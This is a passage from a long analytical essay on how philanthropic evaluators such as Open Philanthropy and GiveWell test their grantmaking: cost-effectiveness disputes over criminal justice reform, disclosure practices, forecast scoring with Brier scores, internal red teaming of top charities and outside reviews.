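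Sempere had first put the average for nationwide reform at $76,000, but readers noticed that he had averaged the ratio of cost to benefit instead of dividing the cost by the average benefit. Suppose a programme costs $1,000 and is equally likely to produce 1 or 100 years of healthy life. Its cost per healthy year is either $1,000 or $10, which averages $505. But someone who funds many such programmes will get an average of 50.5 healthy years for each $1,000, or about $20 per healthy year. Sempere corrected his figures within a week. The average for nationwide reform fell by a factor of nine, and Rikers went from more than five times as expensive as GiveDirectly to about 20% more expensive.

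The comparison with nets still held after this, but it depends heavily on Sempere's guesses about politics. One reader, who disclosed having received money from Open Philanthropy, thought that $500 million to $5 billion might have a 5% to 50% chance of success. That cuts the campaign's cost to a quarter and makes success five times as likely, so the average falls to about $400, between nets and cash. Another reader, from Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps start new charities, had looked at hundreds of policy campaigns and thought a typical one cost $1 million to $1.5 million and had a 10% to 50% chance of success. Sempere's nationwide campaign cost at least 10,000 times as much. The reader thought Sempere might have greatly overestimated the cost, but also suggested reasons why the gap could be real, such as prison reform being unusually hard. Sempere replied that Charity Entrepreneurship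 picks policies because they are easy to change, while voters dislike being soft on criminals. That is a good reason to expect a large difference, but nobody could say how large. The intervals would overlap if Sempere's ranges included values that other informed people found plausible.

Sempere's model also leaves out crime. In *Reasonable Doubt* (2017), David Roodman had reviewed for Open Philanthropy the evidence on how imprisonment affects crime. He concluded that, at the margin, putting more people in prison in the US doesn't reduce crime, because the extra crimes they commit after release cancel out the ones prison prevented. Sempere gave this little weight because the studies measured small changes over short periods and a large reform might make crime more tempting, though he admits he didn't know the literature well. If there were a 25% chance that reform would do harm equal to the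 good he expected, its expected value would halve.

### What the public record could and could not settle

Most of the dispute is about how many prison-years the grants averted per dollar, rather than how bad prison is. If a prison-year is worth $50,000, Cockburn's 250x implies that the grants averted one for every $200 spent. Sempere's inputs imply about $15,000 per prison-year averted, before any judgement about what a prison-year is worth. The two figures differ by a factor of 75.

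National incarceration figures can't show which estimate is closer to the truth. At $200 per prison-year, $130 million would avert 650,000 prison-years, equivalent to about 108,000 fewer people behind bars throughout the six years, or 5% of the American total. At $15,000 per prison-year, it would avert fewer than 9,000. But the US incarceration rate fell by 20% between 2008 and 2019, a decline that began before the first of these grants, and other funders were paying for similar campaigns. Open Philanthropy might have learned more by choosing some similar counties in advance and funding campaigns in only half of them, though activists would probably have objected.

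The public record did help settle a smaller argument. Sempere was suspicious because recorded grants jumped in late 2019, just after Open Philanthropy said that global health was a better use of money. Open Philanthropy replied that it records the full amount of a multi-year grant in the year it makes the grant. Actual spending had stayed at about $25 million a year, including $24 million in 2019.

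This explains the jump, but not why a programme below the new bar kept its full budget for more than two years. Including the exit grant, Open Philanthropy spent over $100 million on criminal justice after July 2019, much as Sempere said. Open Philanthropy defends this by saying that sudden exits hurt grantees and make it harder to hire good people, who don't want to lose their jobs whenever an estimate changes. It also says it had no experience of closing a programme and could perhaps have spent more staff time and less money on the exit. It has since told people in two newer programmes to expect at least five years of funding.

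This is a reasonable defence of a slow exit, but slow exits can be expensive. If criminal justice grants did a quarter as much good per dollar as the alternative, the $52 million exit grant did about as much good as $13 million spent elsewhere. Open Philanthropy also hoped that Just Impact would raise money from others. To make up the difference, Just Impact would need about $156 million from donors who would otherwise have achieved nothing with it. The wider field has struggled since. Inside Philanthropy's *Funding for Criminal Justice Reform* describes a quick rise followed by a hard fall, though the basic figures are unreliable. A leading database showed the MacArthur Foundation giving nothing to the field in 2021, but the foundation reported 58 grants worth $49 million that year.

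For many individual grants, outsiders had almost nothing to check. In its entry for a $255,000 grant, copied in Longterm Wiki's *Mijente — Criminal Justice Reform (2016)*, Open Philanthropy described the grant's purpose in one sentence and said in another that it did not plan to write more. After a casual look at Mijente's website, Sempere doubted that the grant met the bar. He could easily have been wrong, but outsiders had too little information to show it.

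### The retreat from full disclosure

Open Philanthropy used to explain most of its grants in depth, though it found this much harder than it had expected. Writing honestly about a grant meant describing the grantee's weaknesses, and staff sometimes negotiated the wording with a grantee for months. They still thought the write-ups were worthwhile, because grantees corrected the staff's mistakes and writing forced the staff to think more clearly. Staff doubted that any reader checked most of their claims, but readers could pick one that looked wrong and trace it to its source.

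Spot-checking of this kind is more effective than it sounds if enough people do it. Muehlhauser mentions a GiveWell review of the Against Malaria Foundation with 125 endnotes. If the claims supported by five of those endnotes were wrong, a reader who checked five endnotes at random would have a 19% chance of finding an error. Twenty such readers would have a 98% chance of finding at least one between them.

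Karnofsky (2016), in *Update on How We’re Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing*, announced that Open Philanthropy would no longer publish detailed write-ups by default. The cases for grants had become more complicated, and he had spent over 70 hours on two blog posts about the risks of advanced AI that still did not fully explain his view. Outsiders rarely sent useful criticism, perhaps because they had only part of the argument. In politics, a detailed account could also help opponents anticipate what a grantee would do next. Open Philanthropy would still publish basic details of nearly all its grants, explain its major decisions and write about some grants at length.

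He thought GiveWell should continue to disclose nearly everything, because it exists to advise the public and looks for charities it can justify recommending with public evidence. Open Philanthropy mainly advised Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who could ask for any information they wanted. The distinction is sensible, but it only covers the donor's need for information. Tuna and Moskovitz could be fully informed and still overlook the same problems as their staff.

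Whether a write-up is worth its cost depends largely on the size of the grant. Suppose it takes 70 hours at $100 an hour, or $7,000, and there is a 1% chance that a reader's objection moves the money from a 250x grant to a 1,000x one. Moving a $2.5 million grant would do as much good as giving about $1.9 million more at 1,000x, so the 1% chance is worth nearly $19,000. For a $100,000 grant, it is worth $750. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that Open Philanthropy was right to stop writing at length about small grants and should be more reluctant to skip write-ups of large ones.

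For this programme, the most useful thing to publish would have been one paragraph a year comparing each programme's estimated return with the current bar. It would have taken a few hours and given opponents of reform nothing they could use. Critics could then have asked in 2019 why the budget hadn't changed. Instead, Sempere's best evidence was the 250x figure, which Cockburn mentioned in an interview, and Sempere's review appeared seven months after Open Philanthropy had decided to leave.

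Openness also achieves little if critics are afraid to speak. Ozzie Gooen, who had commented on Sempere's drafts, said Open Philanthropy was a very intimidating target because so many potential critics hope to get funding from it. To its credit, Open Philanthropy read a harsher draft and encouraged Sempere to publish.

### Stated reasons and real reasons

A funder can follow every rule in Muehlhauser's guide and still leave out the reason that decided a grant. Sempere listed eight possible explanations for the criminal justice grants. Open Philanthropy's staff told him that three sounded most true: the early calculations looked good, they would learn something from the grants, and a little of their money might influence a lot of other people's money. Several outsiders suspected instead that the funders were motivated by progressive politics or wanted to look less strange. Sempere couldn't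 tell which explanation was right.

There may have been no single reason. Open Philanthropy warned him against treating it as one person with one set of goals, since its decisions are often compromises between staff who disagree. It even said it would be "a good thing" if this made people trust its decisions less. But a public write-up normally presents one coherent argument, which might not be the one that persuaded any of the people involved.

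The way Open Philanthropy produced its write-ups made this more likely. By 2016, programme staff wrote an internal case for each grant, and other staff adapted it for the public after the decision-makers had approved the basic idea. This saved time and let people recommend grants without worrying about appearances, but writing for the public could no longer improve the decision. According to the page about the $52 million exit grant, the grant's investigator reviewed the page but didn't write it, and Just Impact reviewed it before publication. Disclosing this is good practice, and it gives readers a reason to expect a fairly favourable account.

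A better way to test whether a stated reason matters is to see what happens when it stops being true. If cost-effectiveness was the main reason for the programme, the new bar in 2019 should have led to cuts within a year or so. The budget stayed the same until the end of 2021, so something else must have mattered a lot. Open Philanthropy later described a commitment to grantees and staff, which would explain the delay, as would some of Sempere's less flattering theories.

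Clear writing can also make a weak argument more convincing. Sempere's review is in many ways a model of reasoning transparency. It opens with the warning "Dwelling on the negatives", includes the code for every estimate and lists what the models leave out. But one average was nine times too high, and the neat intervals came from numbers he had largely made up. A reader who admired the candour and skipped the comments would have been too confident in the results. Because he had published his code, people found the error within days, which they could not have done with a vaguer essay.

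Publishing the reasoning helps much less when the mistake is in the data. Anyone could read how Evidence Action monitored its chlorine dispensers, but someone had to test the water to discover that the figures were wrong.

### Rough calculations since then

Open Philanthropy later published four examples of its back-of-the-envelope calculations, including one for the tuberculosis trial described earlier. Staff weigh these calculations alongside other considerations, such as a grantee's leadership and track record, and often rerun them with optimistic and pessimistic inputs.

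One example is a grant of about $350,000 to develop a cheap way to test paint for lead with a handheld device. Staff estimated a 50% chance that the method would become an accepted standard. Paint accounts for about 5% of the harm from lead in poorer countries, and countries with 20% of that harm might adopt the method and cut their share of it by 32%. Multiplying these gives 0.16% of the total harm, worth about $3.6 billion a year in Open Philanthropy's units. Staff credited 10% of this to developing the method, assumed that the grant would bring it forward by eight years, and took 80% of the result as their own share. The estimated return is about 6,500x.

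Staff say the grant would still clear their bar of about 2,000x if any one input were at the pessimistic end of its range. But two pessimistic inputs together can put it below the bar. If countries with only 10% of the harm adopt the method, and developing it deserves 5% of the credit instead of 10%, the return falls to about 1,600x. Testing one input at a time is a weak check on a calculation that multiplies a dozen inputs, especially if the same optimism affected several of them.

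A fundraising group spent $300,000 and raised $800,000 for GiveWell's top charities. Staff subtracted 15% because a donor survey suggested that this share came from people who already knew about effective giving. That left $2.27 for every dollar spent, just above the required $2. A 25% discount would have left exactly $2. Whether these donors would have given anyway is the same sort of question as whether prisons would have emptied anyway, and asking the donors is a cheap but not very reliable way to answer it.

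The examples use invented names for the grantees. Readers can check the arithmetic and argue about the assumptions, but they can't ask anyone who knows the organisation whether it deserves the credit. This anonymity is a drawback, although it may be necessary to get grantees to agree to publication.

In his letter of March 2026, Alexander Berger, now chief executive of Coefficient Giving, lists the organisation's biggest wins, including over 100,000 lives saved and better conditions for more than 3 billion farm animals, but not criminal justice reform. Berger also describes hiring Lewis Bollard to run the farm animal programme in 2015, the same year it hired Cockburn, and recalls that the organisation had publicly worried that Bollard was too inexperienced. Both hires were bets on a person, with reservations stated in advance, and by the funder's own account one of them was an enormous success.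 Because these are two of the best-known hires and the letter does not list the bets that failed, they do not establish a success rate of one in two, which would be excellent for hits-based giving.

Berger also mentions that staff have begun using AI tools for grant write-ups and cost-effectiveness calculations. If these tools make writing much less work, one of Karnofsky's main reasons for explaining fewer grants weakens. His other reasons remain, since grantees will still want to negotiate the wording and opponents will still be able to read what is published.

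## Scoring the forecasts made with grants

Even a candid write-up doesn't show whether its author was right, and a grant's benefits may take years to appear. Grantmakers can check some of their reasoning sooner by recording, when they make the grant, how likely they think specific events are by specific dates. In the invented bail campaign, the case for the grant depends on a new prosecutor's promise. The funder could record a 60% chance that the prosecutor ends cash bail for minor charges by December, then check in January whether that happened.

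Open Philanthropy staff began making forecasts with grants in early 2016, according to the organization's *Internal Forecasts*. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) describes the process. Whoever investigates a grant can add a table of predictions, typically three to eight, to the internal write-up. After the grant is approved, the predictions go into a database, and the same person usually scores them later, often when considering a renewal. One investigator gave a 70% chance that a grantee would have staff in at least two European countries besides the UK by January 2018. Another gave an 80% chance that Open Philanthropy would want to renew the grant.

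Numerical forecasts are clearer than verbal ones, since "seems likely" could mean 55% or 90%, and they make it harder to misremember what one expected. In workshop slides titled *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?*, Prieto (2022) describes such forecasts as "silver standard" feedback for work whose impact nobody can estimate precisely.

### How the scoring works

A forecaster is well calibrated if things given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, things given a 20% chance about 20% of the time, and so on. The Brier score measures accuracy more broadly. It is the mean of the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Here are three invented forecasts for the bail campaign:

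| Forecast | Probability | Happened? | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The campaign hires a director by June | 80% | yes | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 |
| The prosecutor ends cash bail for minor charges by December | 60% | no | (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 |
| The jail holds 100 fewer people a year later | 20% | no | (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 |

The Brier score is 0.44 ÷ 3, or about 0.147. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25 whatever happens. But three forecasts are far too few to show skill. If the campaign had failed to hire a director, the score would have been 0.35.

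Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. Suppose 100 grantees each have a milestone to reach, and half of them succeed. A forecaster who says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which grantees will do well. A better forecaster says 80% for half of them and 20% for the rest, and the two groups succeed at those rates. That forecaster is also perfectly calibrated, and scores 0.16. The two forecasters differ in resolution, the ability to separate events that will happen from events that won't.

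### Open Philanthropy's 2022 review

By March 2022, Open Philanthropy's staff had made 2,850 predictions and scored 743 of them as true or false. Their Brier score was 0.217, somewhat better than 0.25. Open Philanthropy also published the results by level of confidence:

| Stated probability | Predictions | Came true |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 44 | 11% |
| 10–20% | 42 | 24% |
| 20–30% | 73 | 27% |
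| 30–40% | 60 | 40% |
| 40–50% | 151 | 46% |
| 50–60% | 100 | 64% |
| 60–70% | 130 | 66% |
| 70–80% | 94 | 69% |
| 80–90% | 41 | 83% |
| Over 90% | 8 | 63% |

In most rows, the results were close to what staff predicted, but only five of the eight most confident predictions came true. Eight is a small sample, but if each prediction had really had a 95% chance of coming true, three or more would fail less than 1% of the time. When Open Philanthropy posted the review on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader pointed out that several other rows near the extremes also suggested overconfidence. Prieto then fitted a line to the results. A slope of 1 would mean no overall overconfidence, and the 95% confidence interval for the slope ran from 0.77 to just under 1, so staff were probably a little overconfident in general.

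The score can be split into three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty

0.217 = 0.004 − 0.037 + 0.250

Uncertainty is the score a forecaster would get by always stating the overall success rate, which was close to half. The miscalibration was small, equivalent to being off by about 6 percentage points. Resolution was only 0.037 out of a possible 0.25. The forecasts were therefore about as informative as sorting the events into two equal groups, with 69% happening in one and 31% in the other.

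Muehlhauser's explanation was that people can become well calibrated just by thinking about the limits of what they know, but need to research each question to improve their resolution. Staff spent only seconds or minutes on most of these forecasts. They may also have picked questions they were especially unsure about, since a third of the scored predictions were between 40% and 60%.

For comparison, untrained volunteers in the first year of the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study, scored 0.21, and the users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, scored 0.150 as a group. These comparisons are rough because the questions were different and those forecasters could update their answers. Prieto also noted that Open Philanthropy's staff didn't seem to be getting more accurate over time, although improving accuracy was one of the main reasons for keeping score.

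### Who chooses the questions

Prieto found no clear link between accuracy and how far ahead staff were looking, but this doesn't show that distant events are easy to predict. Only 13% of the predictions were about events four or more years away. Staff began recording forecasts in 2016, and only four-year forecasts made by March 2018 could have come due in time for the review.

Staff also chose what to forecast, and if they wrote down long-range predictions only when the question seemed manageable, the hard ones would be missing from the data. Open Philanthropy found that scores improve with longer time horizons on PredictionBook, where users pick their own questions, but accuracy falls in the Good Judgment Project, where other people set them. Some slow processes are also fairly simple. For example, whether a research team will publish its findings may depend on only a few steps, even if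 they take five years.

Investigators who choose their own questions can also make their overall score look better. An investigator could give a 95% chance to 100 near-certainties, such as a grantee sending in its annual report. If 95 of them happened, the score would be about 0.05, but nobody would have learned anything useful. Open Philanthropy's staff clearly weren't doing much of this, since about half of the things they predicted didn't happen. They may still have preferred to forecast the less important parts of a grant, where a mistake is less embarrassing. The Brier score doesn't account for importance, so a forecast about a new hire counts as much as one about a new law.

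The person who made a prediction usually also decides whether it came true, and can score it generously when the wording is vague. Prieto was "very scared" of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less useful once people try to do well on it.

Of the 1,345 predictions that had come due, staff had not yet scored 487, mainly because the grants were still active. They had marked another 115 as "not assessed", for example because the wording was too vague or checking would have taken too long. The 487 overdue predictions would need an average Brier score of about 0.30 to raise the overall average to 0.25, the score from always saying 50%. That seems unlikely, but an average somewhat below 0.30 could still remove much of the forecasts' small advantage.

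One forum reader suggested having a colleague read each write-up and choose the questions, which would make it harder to avoid the important ones. Another used dice to set thresholds, such as the number of countries a grantee would be working in. Open Philanthropy was already trying something like the first idea. Prieto thought it would be hard to expand, because good questions require a lot of context, much of it confidential, and investigators have little time to explain it.

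### GiveWell's review and what followed

GiveWell has published its forecasts on grant pages since 2021, according to its *Internal forecasts* (2017, since updated). In its *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024), staff reviewed the 198 forecasts that had resolved, out of 660 made between 2021 and 2023. They called their score "reasonable" but didn't publish it, so outsiders can't compare it with Open Philanthropy's 0.217.

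Events that GiveWell thought unlikely happened slightly more often than it expected, and likely ones slightly less often. Among events it gave a 10–20% chance, the average forecast was 17%, but 25% happened. GiveWell also found that it and its grantees often underestimated how long things would take.

GiveWell couldn't resolve some forecasts because it hadn't finished its own analysis. In January 2022, it gave a 60% chance that by April 2023 its best estimate for the chlorine dispenser grant would be at least 6x to 8x. When April 2023 came, it didn't have enough new data to update the estimate.

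If GiveWell had updated on time, the forecast would probably have come true, because Evidence Action's monitoring still looked fine in 2023. Scoring the forecast on schedule would have meant checking one estimate against another based on the same faulty data.

After the review, GiveWell planned to analyse its forecasts every year and train its researchers. It also started a staff forecasting tournament on subjects including elections and celebrity couples. But neither GiveWell nor Coefficient Giving seems to have published a newer score. In *New Grantmaking Program* (2024), Tereick, who had taken over Open Philanthropy's internal forecasting, still referred readers to the 2022 review. Coefficient Giving closed its Forecasting Fund in March 2026, though it says its grantmakers still often make predictions about their grants. Over a thousand of the predictions pending in March 2022 should have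 come due by now, so a new review could cover more than twice as many as the 2022 review did.

GiveWell has also put some questions to outsiders. *Winners of the Forecast With GiveWell Series* describes a contest on Metaculus in which five people shared $3,500 for the best comments. Some questions were about measured results, such as whether a study in Kenya and India would find that giving people glasses increased household consumption, and whether at least 65% of households in an Indian water programme would have chlorinated water.

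When the US cut foreign aid in early 2025, GiveWell asked several groups how much the country would spend on global health in 2026, as a percentage of its 2024 spending. Outside experts and professional forecasters both expected 52%, while GiveWell's staff expected 36% and the four people who answered on Metaculus expected 71%. GiveWell decided not to put much weight on any one number. Asking several groups revealed the disagreement long before the result was known, which one investigator's forecast can't do, but it costs much more. GiveWell and Open Philanthropy paid $144,000 for the professional forecasts on six questions, or $24,000 per question.

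### Five forecasts about deworming

The forecasts attached to GiveWell's May 2025 deworming grant cover only a small part of the case for the programme:

| Probability | Prediction | Due |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | GiveWell will provide further funding for deworming in Nigeria in 2028 | January 2026 |
| 70% | Surveys in two Nigerian states will find that at least 10% of people are still infected in most affected areas | December 2026 |
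| 60% | Deworm the World will still be supporting deworming in Pakistan in 2028 | January 2029 |
| 65% | The Kenyan government will pay for some deworming activity in 2028, if Deworm the World leaves and no partner replaces it | January 2029 |
| 55% | The same for 2029 | January 2030 |

GiveWell can make the first prediction come true by approving a grant. The prediction tests how well staff can predict their own organisation's decisions, which might help with planning but provides little evidence of whether the money does any good. In June 2026, five months after the result was due, GiveWell still hadn't posted it on the grant page.

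Other predictions are about milestones rather than benefits. Deworm the World could stay in Pakistan without improving anyone's health. In Kenya, surveillance alone would count as deworming activity, so both predictions could come true without any child getting a pill. The predictions may also never resolve, because Deworm the World might raise enough money elsewhere to stay.

Of the five, the Nigerian surveys come closest to measuring children's health. A high infection rate would support GiveWell's view that treatment is still needed there, but it might also mean that earlier treatment had achieved less than people hoped.

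None of the predictions is about adult income, though raising it is the main reason GiveWell funds deworming. The expected gain is so small that a forecast about it would probably never resolve. If all five predictions come true, their Brier score will be 0.133, far better than the 0.25 earned by giving each a 50% chance, even if deworming has no effect on what anyone earns.

### What missed milestones can reveal

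Milestones can still reveal poor judgement much sooner than final results can. Suppose a programme officer keeps giving an 80% chance to things that happen 60% of the time. Out of 20 forecasts, about 12 will come true instead of the expected 16. A well-calibrated forecaster would have 12 or fewer come true only about 3% of the time.

If each write-up contains three to eight forecasts, three to seven grants would provide 20 forecasts. In the earlier example of hits-based giving, an observer needed nearly 200 grants to identify a poor funder by counting successes. Forecasts about the same grant often fail together, so an observer using forecasts would need more than seven grants, but probably still far fewer than 200.

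Someone who is overconfident about hiring and launch dates may well be overconfident about claims that nobody can check. But the skills only partly overlap. Knowing a charity's managers well helps an investigator predict whether they will open an office on time, but not whether the programme works. Forecasts written at the start also miss benefits that nobody expected. At its June 2026 webinar, GiveWell gave the example of its amoxicillin grant in Tanzania, which also led to help with forecasting demand for mosquito nets and HIV drugs.

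Missing a milestone is usually stronger evidence against a grant than meeting one is evidence for it. Evidence Action's chlorine dispensers couldn't have saved anyone if they hadn't been installed, but installing them didn't mean that people would use them. The share of households with chlorine in their water was the most useful thing to forecast. GiveWell did forecast it, but relied on Evidence Action's own staff to measure it.

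## Red teaming and outside review

A forecast can only test what its author thought to ask about. To find other mistakes, evaluators can try red teaming, which means deliberately searching for ways their own analysis could be wrong. They can also ask outsiders to search.

By 2023, donors had given over $1 billion to GiveWell's four top charities on its recommendation, and many researchers had built the case for them over the years. *What We Learned From Red Teaming Our Top Charities* (2024) describes how GiveWell then had about five staff spend two weeks on each charity, looking for the most important problems. Most of them had little experience of the programme, so they had few earlier opinions to defend. Another five to seven researchers who knew the programmes better answered questions and assessed the team's arguments. One to four outside experts also commented on each charity.

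The team found nothing that seriously undermined the case for any of the four. It did find four mistakes that GiveWell thought it should already have caught, and ten other issues that GiveWell had known about but put off addressing.

### Nets from other places

One mistake was underestimating how many children would have had a mosquito net anyway. Based on trials from about 30 years earlier, GiveWell had assumed that only 5% of people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo would get a net without a mass campaign. But clinics there give nets to pregnant women and to children who come for vaccinations, and the country had asked the Global Fund for over 30 million nets for this purpose.

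GiveWell now thinks that 28% of young children in the Congo would sleep under a net without a campaign. That means about 72 of every 100 children who get a net from a campaign benefit, rather than the 95 it estimated before, which lowers the estimate by 24%. The comparison is rough because the old figure was for having a net and the new one is for using it. The estimates for Nigeria, Chad and Zambia fell by similar amounts, but GiveWell made the same grants. With a bar of 8x, a 24% cut changes the decision only for a grant that was below about 10.5x.

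### Two estimates of child deaths

The second mistake had much larger effects. Many of the countries where GiveWell works don't register every death, so researchers estimate death rates largely from household surveys. GiveWell had mostly used figures from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), partly for convenience. The red team compared them with figures from a United Nations group that also models death rates.

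In the Nigerian states where New Incentives worked, the UN's estimates of child deaths were 35% to 40% higher on average than IHME's. States with high death rates in one set of estimates tended to have low rates in the other, so a funder choosing where to expand would favour different states depending on which set it used. For malaria deaths, the UN figure was about 2.5 times IHME's in Chad, about the same in Guinea and less than half in Uganda.

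GiveWell's *Guidance on Burden* (2025) recommends giving similar weight to IHME's estimates, the UN group's estimates and good recent surveys. IHME estimates that 0.69% of children in Chad die of malaria before the age of five, and the UN group estimates 1.6%. The average is about 1.15%, two thirds higher than IHME's figure, and GiveWell raised its own estimate by about 70%.

Averaging the two sources is sensible when nobody knows which is better, but they are not really independent, because both groups extrapolate from household surveys, often the same ones. If mothers tend to leave out children who died, both estimates will probably be too low.

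### What changed in 2024

In December 2025, GiveWell's *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming* estimated that red teaming had led to about $37 million in 2024 grants that GiveWell would not otherwise have made, and had prevented about $20 million in others. GiveWell made about $340 million in grants that year. Using more than one source for disease data accounted for $34 million of the new grants and $14 million of the prevented ones. GiveWell put about $29 million into nets and malaria medicine in Chad, renewed a $5 million vitamin A grant in Cameroon, and decided not to renew a $20 million net campaign in Anambra, Nigeria.

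To get these totals, staff estimated how much credit red teaming deserved for each decision. If it deserved 70% of the credit for turning down a $10 million grant, staff counted $7 million. The credit shares are guesses about what GiveWell would have done without red teaming. If those three places account for all of the change due to disease data, GiveWell gave red teaming nearly full credit for Chad and Cameroon and about 70% for Anambra. If red teaming got half the credit for Chad and Cameroon, the $34 million would be $17 million.

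In 2024, GiveWell predicted that each total would be between $5 million and $40 million. Both totals fell within that range, but GiveWell itself decided how much credit to assign.

Red teaming can change a decision without improving it, and GiveWell has no count of deaths in Chad to check the two sources against. Suppose GiveWell now rates a grant there at 10x, and the benefit is proportional to malaria deaths. If IHME's estimate is right, the grant is worth about 6x, and red teaming has moved money to a worse use. If the UN group's estimate is right, the grant is worth about 14x, and GiveWell is still undervaluing it.

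There are still good reasons to think red teaming helped. A second source makes GiveWell less vulnerable to the optimizer's curse, since it no longer picks places based on one noisy estimate. Red teaming was also cheap. Five people working for eight weeks is about 1,600 hours, or 3% of GiveWell's annual research time. At an illustrative $100 an hour, that costs $160,000. Moving $20 million from 7x grants to 8x ones does as much good as giving another $2.5 million at 8x. Even a small improvement would therefore be worth many times what the original work cost, though the follow-up research cost more.

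### GiveWell's scores for its own progress

GiveWell also scored its progress on each issue, from 0 for none to 10 for completely resolved.

| Issue | Score |
|---|---|
| **Mistakes** | |
| Relying on one source for disease data | 8 |
| Talking too little to outside experts | 8 |
| Ignoring people who would get nets, vaccines or vitamin A elsewhere | 7 |
| Ignoring overlap between programmes | 7 |
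| **Areas for more work** | |
| Inconsistent assumptions across models | 8 |
| Whether nets, drugs and vaccines work as well as assumed | 7 |
| What happens when cash for vaccinations stops | 7 |
| Following up odd monitoring and cost figures | 7 |
| Checking coverage, costs and impact against outside data | 7 |
| Doubts about vitamin A | 7 |
| Other ways of getting treatments to people | 5 |
| Effects on other funders | 5 |
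| Overcomplicated models | 5 |
| Factors the models may miss | 4 |

These scores seem to measure effort as much as results. Work on doubts about vitamin A gets a 7, though GiveWell says it hasn't yet significantly reduced those doubts. The 8 for outside experts reflects about 240 days at conferences and on site visits in 2024, up from 60 the year before. GiveWell thinks these contacts helped it avoid about $4 million in grants, but says the effect is hard to establish.

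Some of the lower scores are easier to believe. GiveWell wanted to know whether other funders would step in if it didn't pay for a programme, but those funders have a reason to tell a rich funder that they wouldn't. So it paid the Center for Global Development, a think tank, $197,000 to ask them instead. It postponed most of its other work on this question when the US cut foreign aid. GiveWell has also added short summaries to complex models like the one for nets, which was 225 lines long, but has made little progress on simplifying the models themselves.

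GiveWell lists all four mistakes on its public mistakes page, under "Smaller issues". It estimates that one of them affected nearly $50 million in a single year.

### Prizes for changing GiveWell's mind

A year before the red teaming, GiveWell ran its Change Our Mind contest, which offered the public prizes for critiques of its cost-effectiveness analyses. It received 49 eligible entries containing about 100 separate suggestions. GiveWell awarded two first prizes of $20,000, eight honourable mentions of $5,000 and 39 participation prizes of $500. It gave another $20,000 to the Happier Lives Institute, whose critique of the deworming model had helped inspire the contest.

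Noah Haber won one of the two first prizes for arguing that the optimizer's curse can lead GiveWell to favour its most uncertain programmes. He wanted GiveWell to simulate the whole range of plausible inputs. GiveWell accepted that this was a problem but worried that simulations would make its models harder to follow and compare. Matthew Romer and Paul Romer Present won the other first prize for examining the water chlorination model. GiveWell expected their work to change its estimate for dispensers by 5% to 10%.

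Other entries had less predictable effects. GiveWell's model added 20% for the protection that vaccinated children give others, and Samantha Field and Yannish Naik thought this was too low. The red team returned to the question in 2023, and GiveWell thought there was a fair chance that it was missing an extra benefit of 40% to 100%. After talking to disease modellers, GiveWell now puts the indirect benefit at 10% to 25%, so the original 20% may have been about right, though it was still worth checking.

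Outsiders can also report errors that don't exist. Alex Bates, who received an honourable mention, thought that GiveWell had counted indirect malaria deaths for one charity and forgotten them for another. GiveWell later concluded that it had not made this mistake, because it calculated the two charities' effects on deaths in different ways. It had already admitted that this part of the model was confusing, and several other entrants had trouble with it too.

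GiveWell chose the winners and decides which suggestions to adopt. It expected the contest to move some money between programmes, but not to add or remove any recommended charity.

### Evaluating the evaluators

Giving What We Can (GWWC) examines charity evaluators and decides whether donors can rely on them. It does not usually evaluate charities itself. In GWWC's *AMA* (2023), a public question-and-answer session, its researchers described their guiding principles as usefulness, justifiability and transparency. In its first round of reviews, in 2023, GWWC decided to rely on GiveWell but not on Animal Charity Evaluators.

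In 2024, Giving What We Can reviewed Founders Pledge's global health fund, which made small, early grants only when a rough calculation put them above ten times the cost-effectiveness of GiveDirectly's cash transfers. Giving What We Can read three of the fund's grant evaluations in full. It found errors, as well as optimistic inputs that it thought the fund hadn't justified, and decided not to recommend the fund.

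The researcher who had run the fund before moving to GiveWell took responsibility for most or all of the errors but questioned the conclusion. Some of the grants had since won GiveWell's support, and none yet looked like a failure, so it seemed odd to the researcher to judge the fund by three early calculations instead of by what happened afterwards. The researcher also argued that small grants don't justify as much research as large ones, and that the calculations left out the chance that a new charity would grow much larger.

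GWWC replied that the successes came in clusters that might not continue, such as charities from one incubator, and that someone else was now choosing the grants. It accepted rough calculations if they were cautious, and acknowledged that a grant might be good even if the calculation didn't show it.

GWWC probably has the better argument about the track record. GiveWell's decision to fund a charity reflects a second evaluator's opinion and is weak evidence of how many people the charity has helped. Three evaluations are a small sample but still informative. If only a fifth of a fund's calculations had serious problems, the chance of finding them in at least two of three calculations picked at random would be about 10%. The point about growth is harder to answer, because one grant that leads to a huge programme could be worth more than all the others, and checking the calculations won't show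 whether a fund is good at spotting such a grant.

### A paid review of the deworming paper

The Unjournal reviews research papers rather than recommendations. It pays experts to evaluate a paper, then publishes their comments and the authors' reply. It chose the paper on deworming and child deaths because a benefit to the next generation might be large enough to change how donors see deworming. Of the two anonymous evaluators, one had a public health background and the other was an expert in econometrics.

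The econometrics expert called the paper by Walker and colleagues "terrific", but also compared it with the plan they had registered in advance. The plan listed deaths before the age of five only as a secondary outcome in an analysis of fertility. The paper left out the plan's first child health outcome, an index of children's health, and the promised corrections for testing many outcomes at once. Without such corrections, researchers who test a dozen unrelated outcomes have a 46% chance of at least one significant result even if nothing has changed. The plan to look at child deaths is therefore less reassuring than it sounds.

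The authors replied that the evaluator had misunderstood which participants they left out, which seems to settle a separate complaint about their method. They also attributed many of the missing tables to a journal's limits for short papers. Neither point explains why a secondary outcome became the main one.

The same evaluator noticed that only about 75% of pupils in the treatment group took the pills, so the group may have had 1.7 or 1.8 extra years of medicine instead of 2.41. If so, each extra year would have to prevent about 10 deaths per 1,000 births instead of 7, which is even harder to explain. Still, both evaluators generally found the paper credible, and one was fairly certain that child deaths had really fallen. GiveWell is much more sceptical of the same trial's income results.

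### How independent the reviewers are

The three outside checks had different strengths:

| | Independence | Access | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change Our Mind | Anyone could enter, but GiveWell judged the entries | Published models and explanations | Prizes of $500 to $20,000 |
| Giving What We Can | Separate organisation that advises similar donors | Full evaluations of selected grants, and discussion with staff | Has to justify its recommendations to donors |
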